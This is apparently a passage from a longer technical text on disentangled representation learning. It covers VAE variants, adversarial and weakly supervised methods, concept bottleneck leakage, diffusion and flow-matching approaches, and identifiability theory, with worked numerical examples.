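Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assumed that every example x arises in two steps: a random draw of latents z from a fixed reference distribution p(z), then a random draw of x from a distribution p(x|z), which the decoder computes. Training should make the observed examples as probable as possible. Calculating their probability directly would mean averaging over every possible z, which is infeasible when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore maximised a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of x:

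average log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of plausible latents that the encoder gives for x, and the average is over samples from it. The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder, given those samples, assigns a high probability to x. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the reference distribution. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

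In the usual set-up, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent, and the reference distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty for one latent is then:

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this comes to ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 0.82 nats. If the encoder gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the latent is pure noise and useless to the decoder. A latent can carry information only if its mean differs between images or its range is narrower than the reference, and both increase the penalty.

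One training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes μ and σ for each latent of each example in a small batch. Kingma and Welling used batches of 100.
2. The program draws a random number ε from the standard bell curve for each latent and sets z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns z into a reconstruction, and the program computes both terms of the objective.
4. The program adjusts the weights of both networks slightly to increase the objective.

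The formula in step 2 makes training practical. To adjust the encoder, the program has to calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the reconstruction. Once ε is fixed, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, so the program can do this with standard calculus.

### A heavier penalty

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed one thing, which was to multiply the penalty by a number β:

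average log p(x|z) − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. The team derived the formula by maximizing reconstruction quality while keeping the KL divergence below a fixed limit, and β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. They reasoned that a tight limit requires an efficient code, and that such a code should represent the factors behind the data separately if those factors vary independently and the reference distribution also has independent latents. They tested this hypothesis on images.

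With β = 5, a model trained on pictures of chairs learned separate latents for camera angle, chair width and leg style without labels for any of them. The ordinary VAE mixed width with angle and leg style. The team used β = 20 for computer-generated faces and β = 250 for photographs of celebrities. No formula gives the right value in advance, so developers have to inspect traversals or compute a disentanglement score, which requires some labels. A high β also loses fine detail in the reconstructions, because the latents carry less information.

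In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind tried to explain why the heavier penalty works. They trained two models on images of a single blurred dot at varying positions. The model with β = 1 spread the dot's two coordinates over four latents, and small changes to a latent sometimes made the dot jump or appear twice. The model with β = 150 used two latents, and the dot moved smoothly.

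Burgess and colleagues start their explanation from the noise in the latents. Under a heavy penalty, the encoder's ranges for different images are wide and overlap, so the decoder often receives a value that could equally have come from another image. This causes the least reconstruction error if neighbouring values belong to similar images, which accounts for the smoothness. But it doesn't explain why each latent should follow a single factor, since a code that stored the dot's position along two diagonals would be just as smooth. Their explanation for this is that some factors improve the reconstruction more than others, so it helps to encode them more precisely. The encoder sets the precision of each latent separately, so it can only give two factors different precision if they are in different latents. By the same reasoning, two factors that improve the reconstruction equally, as horizontal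 and vertical position probably do, need not be in separate latents.

### Raising the capacity during training

Burgess and colleagues also proposed a version that avoids a permanently heavy penalty. It sets a target C for the KL divergence, which is an upper bound on the information that the latents carry about an average image, and penalises any deviation from the target:

average log p(x|z) − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

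The weight γ was 1,000, large enough to keep the divergence close to C. C rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. For scale, 5 nats are enough to tell apart about 150 equally likely cases. The idea is that early in training, the latents have room only for the factor that improves the reconstruction most. As the capacity rises, the model starts to store further factors in unused latents without disturbing the earlier ones.

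To check the order in which factors enter, the team trained a simplified model that received the true factors and learned only how precisely to pass each one on. The data were dSprites, a standard set of white shapes on a black background that vary in position, size, rotation and type of shape. Below 5 nats, the model passed on only position. Size began to appear at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right type of shape at 15.4 nats and also the right rotation at 23.8 nats. This result supports the predicted order, but because the model started from factors that were already separate, it can't show that an encoder working from pixels would separate them.

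Burgess and colleagues trained a full encoder and decoder with the rising target on a coloured version of dSprites. Traversals changed position, size, shape, rotation or colour one at a time, and the reconstructions were hard to distinguish from the originals. The evidence for this model is pictures that the researchers judged by eye. For computer-generated images of chairs, even they were unsure which latents would have been right.

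All of these objectives rank factors by their effect on the reconstruction, which for images mostly means by the number of pixels they change. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that when capacity is scarce, the model does not encode the factor with the smallest effect. Disentanglement can reduce accuracy in this way. For example, a tiny calcification on a mammogram changes very few pixels but may decide the diagnosis, and the prediction head cannot use it if the encoder has discarded it.

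### Splitting the penalty into three parts

The heavier penalty of the β-VAE is a blunt tool, because it discourages dependence between latents and information in the latents at the same time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL penalty, averaged over the dataset, is exactly the sum of three parts:

| Part | What it measures | Effect of a higher weight |
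|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much the latents reveal about which example they came from | Less detail in reconstructions |
| Total correlation | How strongly the latents depend on one another across the dataset | More independent latents |
| Per-latent KL | How far each latent's overall distribution is from the bell curve | Latents closer to the standard scale |

Total correlation is the KL divergence between the latents' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if each kept its own spread of values but varied independently of the rest. For two jointly Gaussian latents with correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.8, this is −½ ln 0.36, or about 0.51 nats. If the objective gives total correlation a weight of 4, the penalty is about 2.04. Reducing the correlation to 0.5 would lower the total correlation to about 0.14 nats and the penalty to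 about 0.58.

The β-TCVAE, introduced by Chen, Li and colleagues, raises only the weight on total correlation and leaves the other two weights at 1. Suppose the two correlated latents also carry 10 nats of mutual information and have a per-latent KL of 0.2 nats. The β-VAE with β = 4 multiplies all three terms by 4, for a penalty of 4 × (10 + 0.51 + 0.2), or about 42.8. The β-TCVAE with the same weight has a penalty of 10 + 4 × 0.51 + 0.2, or about 12.2. Nearly all the additional penalty in the β-VAE comes from the mutual information term, so training can reduce it most easily by discarding detail.

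Total correlation has a simple formula for two Gaussians, but it is harder to compute during training because it depends on the distribution of latents over the whole dataset, and each training step only has a small batch. The team estimated it by reweighting the examples in the batch. The estimate is biased, but it needs no additional network. On dSprites and a set of synthetic faces, the β-TCVAE separated the factors better than the β-VAE at high weights and also modeled the data better.

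The team also tried removing the penalty on mutual information altogether, which made no significant difference. Researchers have argued both that latents should carry as much information as possible and that limiting the information makes them disentangle. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes the role of the mutual information term as controversial.

### Two methods with a competing network

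Kim and Mnih (2018) independently arrived at an equivalent objective, FactorVAE, in *Disentangling by Factorising*. It subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective. The penalty in the ordinary objective already includes the total correlation once, so γ = 3 corresponds to a weight of 4 in the β-TCVAE.

FactorVAE makes the estimate differently, by training a second network, the discriminator, to recognise whether a set of latents is genuine or shuffled. Suppose three images have the latents (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Shuffling each latent separately across the batch might give (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each latent still takes the values 1, 2 and 3, but the link between the two is gone. If the latents were already independent, shuffling would make no difference that a discriminator could detect.

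Let D be the probability the discriminator assigns to a set of latents being genuine. The average of ln(D / (1 − D)) over genuine latents then estimates the total correlation. A set with D = 0.5 contributes 0 to the average, while one with D = 0.8 contributes ln 4, about 1.39. Training alternates between updating the encoder and decoder to reconstruct well while keeping this average low, and updating the discriminator to tell genuine latents from shuffled ones, using a new batch that is then shuffled. Adversarial training is often unstable for images, but Kim and Mnih found it stable here, probably because ten latents are much easier to compare than thousands of pixels.

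They also warn that low total correlation is necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient. Latents that are pure noise have a total correlation of zero, and so do some informative latents that thoroughly mix the factors. If a and b are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent, although each blends both factors. No penalty on dependence can distinguish this mixed pair from the original a and b, and the mathematical case for supervision starts from this fact.

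*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, instead of an autoencoder. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. InfoGAN divides the generator's input into ordinary noise and a short code c, and an auxiliary network predicts the code from each generated image. The generator's objective includes a reward for correct predictions, which is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and image. Without this reward, the generator could produce images that don't depend on the code.

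On handwritten digits, the team used a code with one ten-way choice and two continuous numbers. The auxiliary network quickly recovered the maximum possible information about the ten-way choice, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats. The choice mostly determined which digit appeared. When the team matched each of the ten options to a digit, the resulting classifier had a 5% error rate, although training had used no labels. The continuous numbers controlled the digit's slant and width.

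InfoGAN is less convenient for prediction, which requires inferring the latents of a real image. The auxiliary network can do this, but it is trained only on generated images. Higgins and colleagues also criticise InfoGAN's unstable training and the loss of variety in its images. They add that the developer has to guess the number and type of codes beforehand, as with the ten-way choice for ten digits.

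### Labels, pairs and divided latents

None of these methods gives a developer a way to request a latent for a particular property. Labels do. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, compare three cheaper alternatives to labelling every factor of every example:

- In restricted labelling, the data include the true values of some factors.
- In match pairing, the data include pairs of examples known to share the value of a particular factor.
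- In rank pairing, somebody has recorded which example in each pair has more of a factor, such as which of two objects is larger.

Pairs of related images are often available without annotation. For example, a lamp may move between two neighbouring video frames while everything else stays in place, and two scans of one patient share the anatomy but not the machine settings. Chen, Duan and colleagues describe some earlier methods that reserve certain latents for the factors a pair shares and force those latents to take the same value for both images. The remaining latents must then encode the factor that differs. These methods require knowing which factors the pair shares.

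*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) studies pairs of images that share some factors when the learner knows neither which ones nor how many. The learner can estimate which factors are shared by comparing the images' latents. Suppose the encoder gives (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) for one image and (1.1, 2.0, 3.0) for the other. The first two latents barely differ, so they probably hold shared factors, and training can make them exactly equal across the pair. Only the third can then represent the change. Over many pairs in which different factors change, this encourages each latent to specialise.

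Other methods use labels to divide the latents into two groups, one for what the labels describe and one for everything else. Labels often leave out detail. The true-or-false label "wears glasses", for example, doesn't record the thickness, tint or shape of the glasses. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) therefore reserves several latents for properties that go with a label. The encoder could still put this information in the remaining latents, because it would help the reconstruction there too. To prevent this, the method trains a separate network to predict the label from the remaining latents, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail.

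With several labels, information about different labels could still mix within the group of latents reserved for them. *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs* (2020) addresses this by giving each label its own latent and predicting the label from that latent alone, so the prediction for glasses cannot use the latent for hair colour. A prediction head then receives latents that are matched to known labels from the start, along with the remaining unlabelled latents.

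### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, the prediction head receives only the named concepts. For a photograph of a mole, these might be an irregular border, uneven colour and a large diameter. Developers can train the concept network and the head one after the other or together. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the concepts and the errors on the outcome.

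The design is readable and also lets people correct the model's concepts. If the model marks a border as irregular but a dermatologist sees that it is regular, they can change that concept and get a new prediction. However, every concept needs labels, and the head can't use any information outside the list of concepts.

Unlabelled information can still get through, a problem known as leakage. Most concept networks output a probability, and its exact value can encode information beyond the concept. Suppose all the moles have irregular borders, but only some are cancerous. After joint training, the network might output 0.99 for the cancerous moles and 0.81 for the harmless ones. Both values exceed a threshold of 0.5, so every border prediction is correct. But if the head computes the log-odds of cancer as −90 + 100c, where c is the border probability, it gets +9 for cancerous moles and −9 for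 harmless ones, which separates them perfectly.

The explanation "high risk because of an irregular border" is then false, because all of these moles have irregular borders. The network has detected some other sign of cancer in the pixels and encoded it in the exact value of the probability. Corrections also fail, because a dermatologist who is certain that a harmless mole has an irregular border might raise its value from 0.81 to 1, and the log-odds would jump from −9 to +10. The accuracy of the outcome and concept predictions does not reveal the problem.

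Training the concept network first, without the outcomes, removes the training pressure to encode extra information in the concepts but does not prevent leakage. The network may be less confident about the borders of one type of mole, and the head can learn to use that difference. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 stops leakage through confidence levels, since ten concepts can then carry at most ten bits, but it may reduce accuracy because some of the discarded information was useful. Developers can instead pass unnamed latents to the head alongside the concepts. This makes the additional information visible but leaves part of every prediction unexplained.

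Leakage also complicates comparisons of accuracy. When a concept model is as accurate as a black box, its concepts may be sufficient for the task, or its concept values may carry additional information that the concept labels don't describe.

### Diffusion and flow matching

VAEs tend to produce blurry images, so researchers have moved to newer image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. It does not naturally produce a short list of latents, so a disentangling version needs an additional encoder. In EncDiff (Yang et al., 2024), the encoder turns the image into a set of factors, and the denoising network uses them through cross-attention, which can weight the factors differently for each part of the image.

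Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, keep the cross-attention but replace the denoising. Their training procedure has five steps:

1. A pretrained encoder, which stays fixed, compresses the image into a grid of numbers, z₁.
2. A second encoder, which is trainable, turns the same image into 20 short lists of numbers, or tokens. Ideally, each token describes one factor.
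3. The program draws random noise z₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes noise and image as (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁.
4. A network looks at the mixture, consults the tokens and predicts the direction from noise to image, z₁ − z₀. For a single number with z₀ = −1, z₁ = 3 and t = 0.25, the mixture is 0 and the correct answer is 4.
5. At each location in the grid, the method divides the predicted movement among the tokens in shares that add up to 1. A penalty discourages tokens from claiming the same movement.

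To generate an image, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted directions. Swapping one token between two images before generation shows what that token controls. In the team's examples, the swap transferred properties such as wall colour or object shape and left the rest of the image unchanged.

The table gives DCI-D scores on three standard image datasets. DCI-D ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when each part of a representation is specific to one factor. DyGA is a diffusion method from 2025. The number after ± is the spread over repeated runs.

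| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.161 ± 0.019 | 0.611 ± 0.101 | 0.240 ± 0.051 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.140 ± 0.019 | 0.613 ± 0.114 | 0.237 ± 0.056 |
| EncDiff | 0.279 ± 0.022 | 0.969 ± 0.030 | 0.685 ± 0.044 |
| DyGA | 0.414 ± 0.013 | 0.938 ± 0.001 | 0.627 ± 0.002 |
| Flow matching | 0.487 ± 0.034 | 0.977 ± 0.032 | 0.710 ± 0.022 |

The large gain comes from replacing VAEs with diffusion models. Flow matching adds a clear further gain only on Cars3D. On the other two datasets, it beats EncDiff by 0.008 and 0.025, which is within the spread of the results.

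Most of the benefit also seems to come from cross-attention, which the method shares with EncDiff. Replacing cross-attention with a simpler way of feeding in the tokens lowered the MPI3D-toy score from 0.710 to 0.440, while removing the penalty on overlapping tokens lowered it only to 0.637. The penalty may help less because it mainly pushes tokens towards different locations in the grid, whereas an object's colour and shape occupy the same location.

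Chi and colleagues also tested prediction with few labels. On Shapes3D, a classifier using their method and trained on 100 labelled examples kept 89.0% of the accuracy it reached with 10,000, compared with 86.3% for DyGA. On MPI3D-toy, the figures were 75.9% and 75.7%. These are ratios, so a method with poor accuracy throughout could still score well. The classifier was a set of boosted trees, which people can't interpret, so the test measures how efficiently each method uses labels, not interpretability.

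This method represents each factor as a list of numbers rather than a single latent. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) also do this in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, where they train a model without labels. Their encoder produces one long vector in which several factors are superimposed. Combining this vector with a factor's fixed random key recovers a noisy version of that factor's value, which the model replaces with the nearest entry from a learned list. They report the best overall results on five of six measures across four datasets, with relative gains of roughly 5 to 10% on the main ones. They also calculate that adding more factors to a vector of fixed length eventually stops increasing its total capacity, because each additional factor makes the others noisier.

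A linear prediction head can still use factors that are each represented by a token of several numbers, and summing the contributions of those numbers gives one total per factor. But a reader can no longer say that the outcome becomes more likely as the factor increases, because a list of numbers has no single direction of increase.

### From latents to a prediction

In *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023), Klein, Carvalho and colleagues built a complete pipeline for medical images, with a prediction head on top of an encoder trained by the β-TCVAE method. The electrocardiogram studies use similar steps. A simplified version with two latent variables and invented numbers shows how to read a prediction.

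Suppose a dermatologist submits a photograph of a mole. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent, and the head uses only the means, so that the same photograph always gets the same result. For this photograph, the means are a = 1 and b = −0.5.

The latents have no names yet. To find out what *a* represents, the developer decodes a series of images with *a* at values from −3 to 3 and *b* fixed at −0.5. If only the size of the mole changes, the developer can call *a* "size". A second traversal, varying *b* instead, suggests that *b* is the brightness of the surrounding skin. The developer has to repeat this for other photographs, since a latent may have different effects on different images. Klein and colleagues found that some latents for handwritten digits changed the same property in every image, such as thickness or slant, while the effect of others depended on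 the image.

The head is a logistic regression, which computes the log-odds of cancer as:

−2 + 1.5a + 0.4b

For this photograph, the result is −2 + 1.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 0.33. Each latent's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value:

| Term | Calculation | Contribution to log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −2.0 | Start at 0.135 |
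| Size (a) | 1.5 × 1 | +1.5 | Multiply by 4.48 |
| Skin brightness (b) | 0.4 × (−0.5) | −0.2 | Multiply by 0.82 |
| Total | | −0.7 | 0.497 |

The contributions add up in log-odds but not in probability. Skin brightness lowers the probability from 0.38 to 0.33 if the reader considers size first, but from 0.12 to 0.10 if the reader considers brightness first. Each feature's contribution in percentage points therefore depends on the arbitrary order in which the reader considers the features.

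The calculation also leaves out the encoder's uncertainty. If the standard deviation for a is 0.5, values of 0.5 and 1.5 are both quite plausible, and they give probabilities of 0.19 and 0.51. A doctor who sees only the table would not know that an error in the size estimate alone could move the patient across a threshold.

A logistic head computes its prediction from the sum of the latents' contributions, each of which is the latent's value times a fixed weight. Klein and colleagues used a small neural network as the head, which can capture interactions between latents but has no fixed weight for each one. They therefore had to estimate the contributions with post-hoc methods, which can be wrong about how the model works. They also made heatmaps showing which pixels influence each latent, to check the names they had given the latents.

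In a test with coloured digits, digit and colour always changed together in the training images because each of the three digits had its own colour. The encoder put both into a single latent, and the head relied almost entirely on it. Someone who read the head correctly still could not tell whether the model recognises shapes or colours. When some training images showed digits in other colours, the encoder also captured other features of the digits, and the head used them.

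The pipeline was more informative for retinal scans. An ordinary heatmap highlighted the top and bottom of a scan, where many images have trimmed edges that could identify the patient. This suggested that the model was using the edges as a shortcut. But the estimated contributions indicated that the head relied mostly on two latents for the brightness and the curvature of the outer retina, not on the one that mainly held the edges. The edges also appeared to a lesser extent in a latent that mixed many features, so the separation was incomplete.

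Klein and colleagues acknowledge that compressing images into a few latents affects how well the model predicts. They point developers who care only about performance to more accurate ways of training the encoder, but these reduce interpretability.

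## What mathematical theory says can be learned, and at what cost

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled images alone cannot guarantee that an encoder's latents will match the properties that produced the images. Methods can still achieve disentanglement, but they must rely on something besides the data, such as labels or an assumption about how those properties affect the images.

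### The impossibility theorem

The theorem uses the same picture of the world as the VAE, in which nature draws some factors at random and then generates an example from them. It applies whenever there are at least two factors and they vary independently, so that their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions that turn the factors into an alternative set with two properties:

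- Changing any one of the original factors changes all of the alternative factors, at almost every point.
- The alternative factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the originals.

The mixed pair that Kim and Mnih warned about is the simplest case. Let *a* be the size of a mole and *b* the brightness of the surrounding skin, and suppose that both follow the standard bell curve independently. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, and reversing one of them, gives:

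u = (a + b)/√2
v = (a − b)/√2

Both u and v have a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so the pair (u, v) has the same distribution as (a, b). But if the mole's size increases by 1, both u and v increase by 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The distribution of images is unchanged too. If one decoder draws images from a and b, another can compute a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2 and then draw the same images. A method that uses only images therefore cannot determine which pair generated them. If its latents match one pair, each latent mixes the two variables of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

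The same problem arises with distributions other than bell curves. Suppose both factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we replace each value with the point at the same percentile on the bell curve, rotate the pair, and convert back to percentiles, we get two new factors that are again independent and evenly spread. For example, the factors 0.50 and 0.80 become 0 and 0.84 on the bell curve, then 0.595 and −0.595 after the rotation, and finally 0.72 and 0.28. The theorem covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

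Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published a closely related result for independent component analysis in 1999. If the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, the method can recover the sources up to order and scale. They showed that this guarantee no longer holds if the mixture can be nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues regard the explicit construction of completely entangled alternatives as the main novelty of their theorem.

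### Why accuracy cannot reveal the right axes

A prediction task does not distinguish the two pairs of latents either, because a linear head can make the same predictions from both, as with the two codes for the arrowhead in the first section. In the previous section's dermatology example, the log-odds of cancer were −2 + 1.5a + 0.4b. Substituting the formulas for a and b gives −2 + 1.34u + 0.78v. The table shows both versions for the same photograph.

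| | Latent values | Weights | Contributions | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | a = 1, b = −0.5 | 1.5 and 0.4 | +1.5 and −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Rotated axes | u = 0.35, v = 1.06 | 1.34 and 0.78 | +0.475 and +0.825 | −0.7 |

The two models have the same accuracy and AUC on any test set, but their explanations differ. On the original axes, mole size raises the risk and skin brightness lowers it slightly. On the rotated axes, both latents raise the risk, and the one with the smaller weight contributes more. A traversal of u would show the mole growing while the skin gets lighter, a change that is hard to name and of little use to a dermatologist.

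### What makes factors identifiable

Factors are identifiable if any two models that fit the data equally well must have the same latents, apart from their order and a separate rescaling or stretching of each one. Researchers have found several ways to make factors identifiable, all of which rule out alternatives like u and v.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use an auxiliary variable, which is something the developer observes alongside each example. It could be a time index, a noisy class label or almost any other measurement. Their model makes these assumptions:

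1. For any given value of the auxiliary variable, the latents are independent of one another.
2. The auxiliary variable changes the distribution of each latent, and that distribution belongs to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the bell curve.
3. The decoder never maps two different sets of latents to the same output. It can otherwise be as complicated as necessary.
4. Any noise is independent of the latents and added to the decoder's output.

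Suppose the photographs come from two clinics, and the auxiliary variable records which one. At the first clinic, size and skin brightness both have a variance of 1. Unusually small and unusually large moles are more common at the second clinic, so size has a variance of 4 there, while brightness still has a variance of 1. The rotated latents u and v are still independent at the first clinic, but at the second their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and their correlation is 0.6. This violates the first assumption, so only the model with a and b still fits.

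The clinics have to differ in the right way. If moles at the second clinic were larger on average but varied just as much, u and v would be independent at both clinics and the ambiguity would remain. The general result has the same gap. Let T be the function of a latent through which the auxiliary variable affects its distribution, such as its square if only the variance changes. The true latents z* and the learned latents z are then related by:

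(T₁*(z₁*), …, Tₙ*(zₙ*)) = A (T₁(z₁), …, Tₙ(zₙ))

The matrix A could still mix the latents. Roughly speaking, if the auxiliary variable does more than shift averages, A reduces to a reordering, and each learned latent depends on a single true one. The clinic example rules out only rotations. Ruling out every nonlinear mixture requires an auxiliary variable that changes the distributions in more varied ways.

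On synthetic data with known latents, Khemakhem and colleagues' method came close to the true joint distribution of data and latents, while a VAE without the auxiliary variable did not. With real data, the main difficulty is the first assumption, that the true factors are independent within each clinic. A developer cannot check this directly because nobody observes those factors.

The pair-based methods from the previous section don't need this assumption. If two photographs differ only in the size of the mole, one latent changes on the original axes but two change on the rotated axes, so these methods can tell the original axes from the rotated ones.

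### Known actions and sparse effects

Experiments on an object provide another source of information. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026) consider an object with an unknown mass and electric charge. One experiment measures the gravitational force on it, which depends only on its mass, and another measures the force in an electric field, which depends only on its charge. Their theory requires each experiment to use as few latents as its outcome needs. Using mass and charge as the two latents meets this requirement, but using mass and "mass plus charge" does not, because predicting the electric force would take both latents although the outcome has only one dimension.

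The guarantee depends on which experiments are available. If the scientist can measure gravity alone or both forces together, but never the electric force alone, "mass" and "mass plus charge" become an acceptable pair. The theory then guarantees a separate latent for mass but not for charge. The proof applies to representations that meet the requirement exactly, but the team gives only a heuristic argument, supported by experiments, that its neural network approximates them.

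Sparsity can replace known actions when each factor affects only a few things. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physical system with two parameters, each of which influences a different measured quantity. A graph of these influences has two arrows. If a model learns half the sum and half the difference of the parameters as its latents, each quantity depends on both latents, and the graph needs four arrows. A model allowed no more arrows than the true system therefore has to separate the parameters.

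This works for a parameter only if no other parameter influences all the quantities it influences. If every parameter affects every quantity, all graphs are equally dense and sparsity does not help. The condition is easier to meet if the graph can change over time. For example, the masses of two balls affect their motion only when they collide, so a moment when only one parameter acts can separate the two. In practice, nobody knows how many arrows the true system has, so the team penalises arrows during training instead of limiting their number.

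Two other papers use sparsity for data in general. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves that individual latents are identifiable from the pattern of which measurements depend on which latents, if that pattern is varied enough. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) combines sparsity with independent latents. When its conditions hold, it identifies the latents exactly, but it leaves approximate identification of individual latents to future work.

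Interventions, which change the process that generates the factors, can also help. Studies in causal representation learning often assume that each intervention changes exactly one latent's mechanism and cuts that latent off from its usual causes. Some also require interventions in matched pairs. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) relaxes these conditions but guarantees separation only between blocks of latents, not within them.

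### Restrictions on the decoder

All of these methods need data with additional structure. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) instead restricts how factors may affect the data. The pixel changes caused by slight changes in two different factors must be orthogonal, which means that multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero.

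For example, suppose increasing a by 1 raises one pixel by 3, and increasing b by 1 raises another pixel by 1. The effects are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the products of their matching entries sum to zero. On the rotated axes, u and v have effects (2.12, 0.71) and (2.12, −0.71), and the sum is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, so the restriction rules out the rotated decoder. But if a and b had equally strong effects, the sum would be zero on the rotated axes too. Simon and colleagues' result for independent factors therefore allows at most one Gaussian factor, since rotating independent non-Gaussian factors usually makes them dependent.

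The theory also extends to dependent factors, as long as every combination of factor values can occur. Hair length and gender are correlated, but all combinations exist, so they can count as separate factors. The theory does not cover the lamp, pendulum and shadow from the first section, because each combination of lamp position and pendulum angle allows only one shadow length.

Simon and colleagues' result is probably better described as an example of what the impossibility theorem requires, because the theorem concerns arbitrary decoders and they exclude most of them. They present it as a challenge to the theorem. Whether real factors have orthogonal effects is a separate question. A doctor, for example, has no reason to expect two symptoms to change the pixels of a scan in orthogonal directions.

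A stricter restriction, called local isometry, also requires equal changes in different factors to change the image by equal amounts, once a fixed unit is chosen for each factor. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) show in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* that this condition fails even for a coloured shape on a black background. Changing the hue affects every pixel of the shape, while changing the size affects only its edge. If the shape becomes four times as wide, the effect of hue doubles relative to the effect of size, so no fixed choice of units works. Their method instead requires the developer to specify the geometry of the factor space, for example that hue forms a circle whose circumference grows with size.

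*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) drops the assumption of a decoder that works for the whole dataset. Cunningham's method looks for independent directions of change around a single data point, and he designed it for encoders already trained for another purpose. The table compares the assumptions.

| Work | Needed besides ordinary examples | Main assumption | What the method separates |
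|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-Gil and colleagues | Outcomes of known experiments | Outcomes depend only on fixed properties, without randomness | Properties that the experiments single out |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | Recordings over time | Each parameter has few effects, and the model uses no more arrows than the true system | Parameters that do not share all their effects with another |
| *Block Disentanglement in CRL* | Data from several interventions | Weaker conditions on interventions than usual | Blocks of latents |
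| Simon and colleagues | Nothing | Factors have orthogonal effects, and all combinations can occur | Single factors |
| Gupta and colleagues | The shape of the factor space | The supplied shape is correct | Two factors (so far) |
| Cunningham | A measure of distance, for example from a trained encoder | The data density is known near the point | Directions around one data point |

The methods that need the least additional data tend to rely on the assumptions that are hardest to check. An engineer can verify that an experiment measured only gravity, but a hospital with unlabelled scans cannot directly test whether the unknown factors behind them have orthogonal effects.

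### Why VAEs often find useful axes

The theorem seems hard to reconcile with the β-VAE's success on images of chairs. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced this success to a shortcut in the usual VAE, as Burgess and colleagues had suspected. The encoder does not allow the noise in different latents to be correlated. Developers probably chose this design because it is easy to compute, but as a side effect, rotating the latents changes the objective's value.

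Their example is a decoder that turns two latents, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the latents causes errors in the outputs. If the noise has standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, the average squared error is:

(4² + 3² + 5²) σₓ² + (1² + 1² + 1²) σᵧ² = 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

The KL penalty rises with precision, so fixing the penalty roughly fixes the product of σₓ and σᵧ. If that product is 1, the lowest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5, and the model reaches it by encoding x much more precisely than y. After a 45-degree rotation, the error is 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², and its minimum is about 52.4. Both latents now affect the outputs about equally, so the model can no longer reduce the error much by encoding one more precisely than the other. The rotated code can carry the same information, but it causes more than twice as much error for the same penalty.

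The effects of x and y on the outputs overlap slightly, though, so turning the original axes by about 5 degrees would reduce the minimum error to about 23.2. A VAE therefore favours axes with orthogonal effects on the output, as principal component analysis (PCA) does for linear data. These axes match the true factors only if the true factors have orthogonal effects too.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by allowing the noise in different latents to be correlated. On the dSprites shapes, the average disentanglement score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to a plain autoencoder's 0.09. On a simple linear dataset, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71. Uncorrelated noise therefore seems to account for much of the β-VAE's success, but even with it, the dSprites scores were low on average and varied widely between runs.

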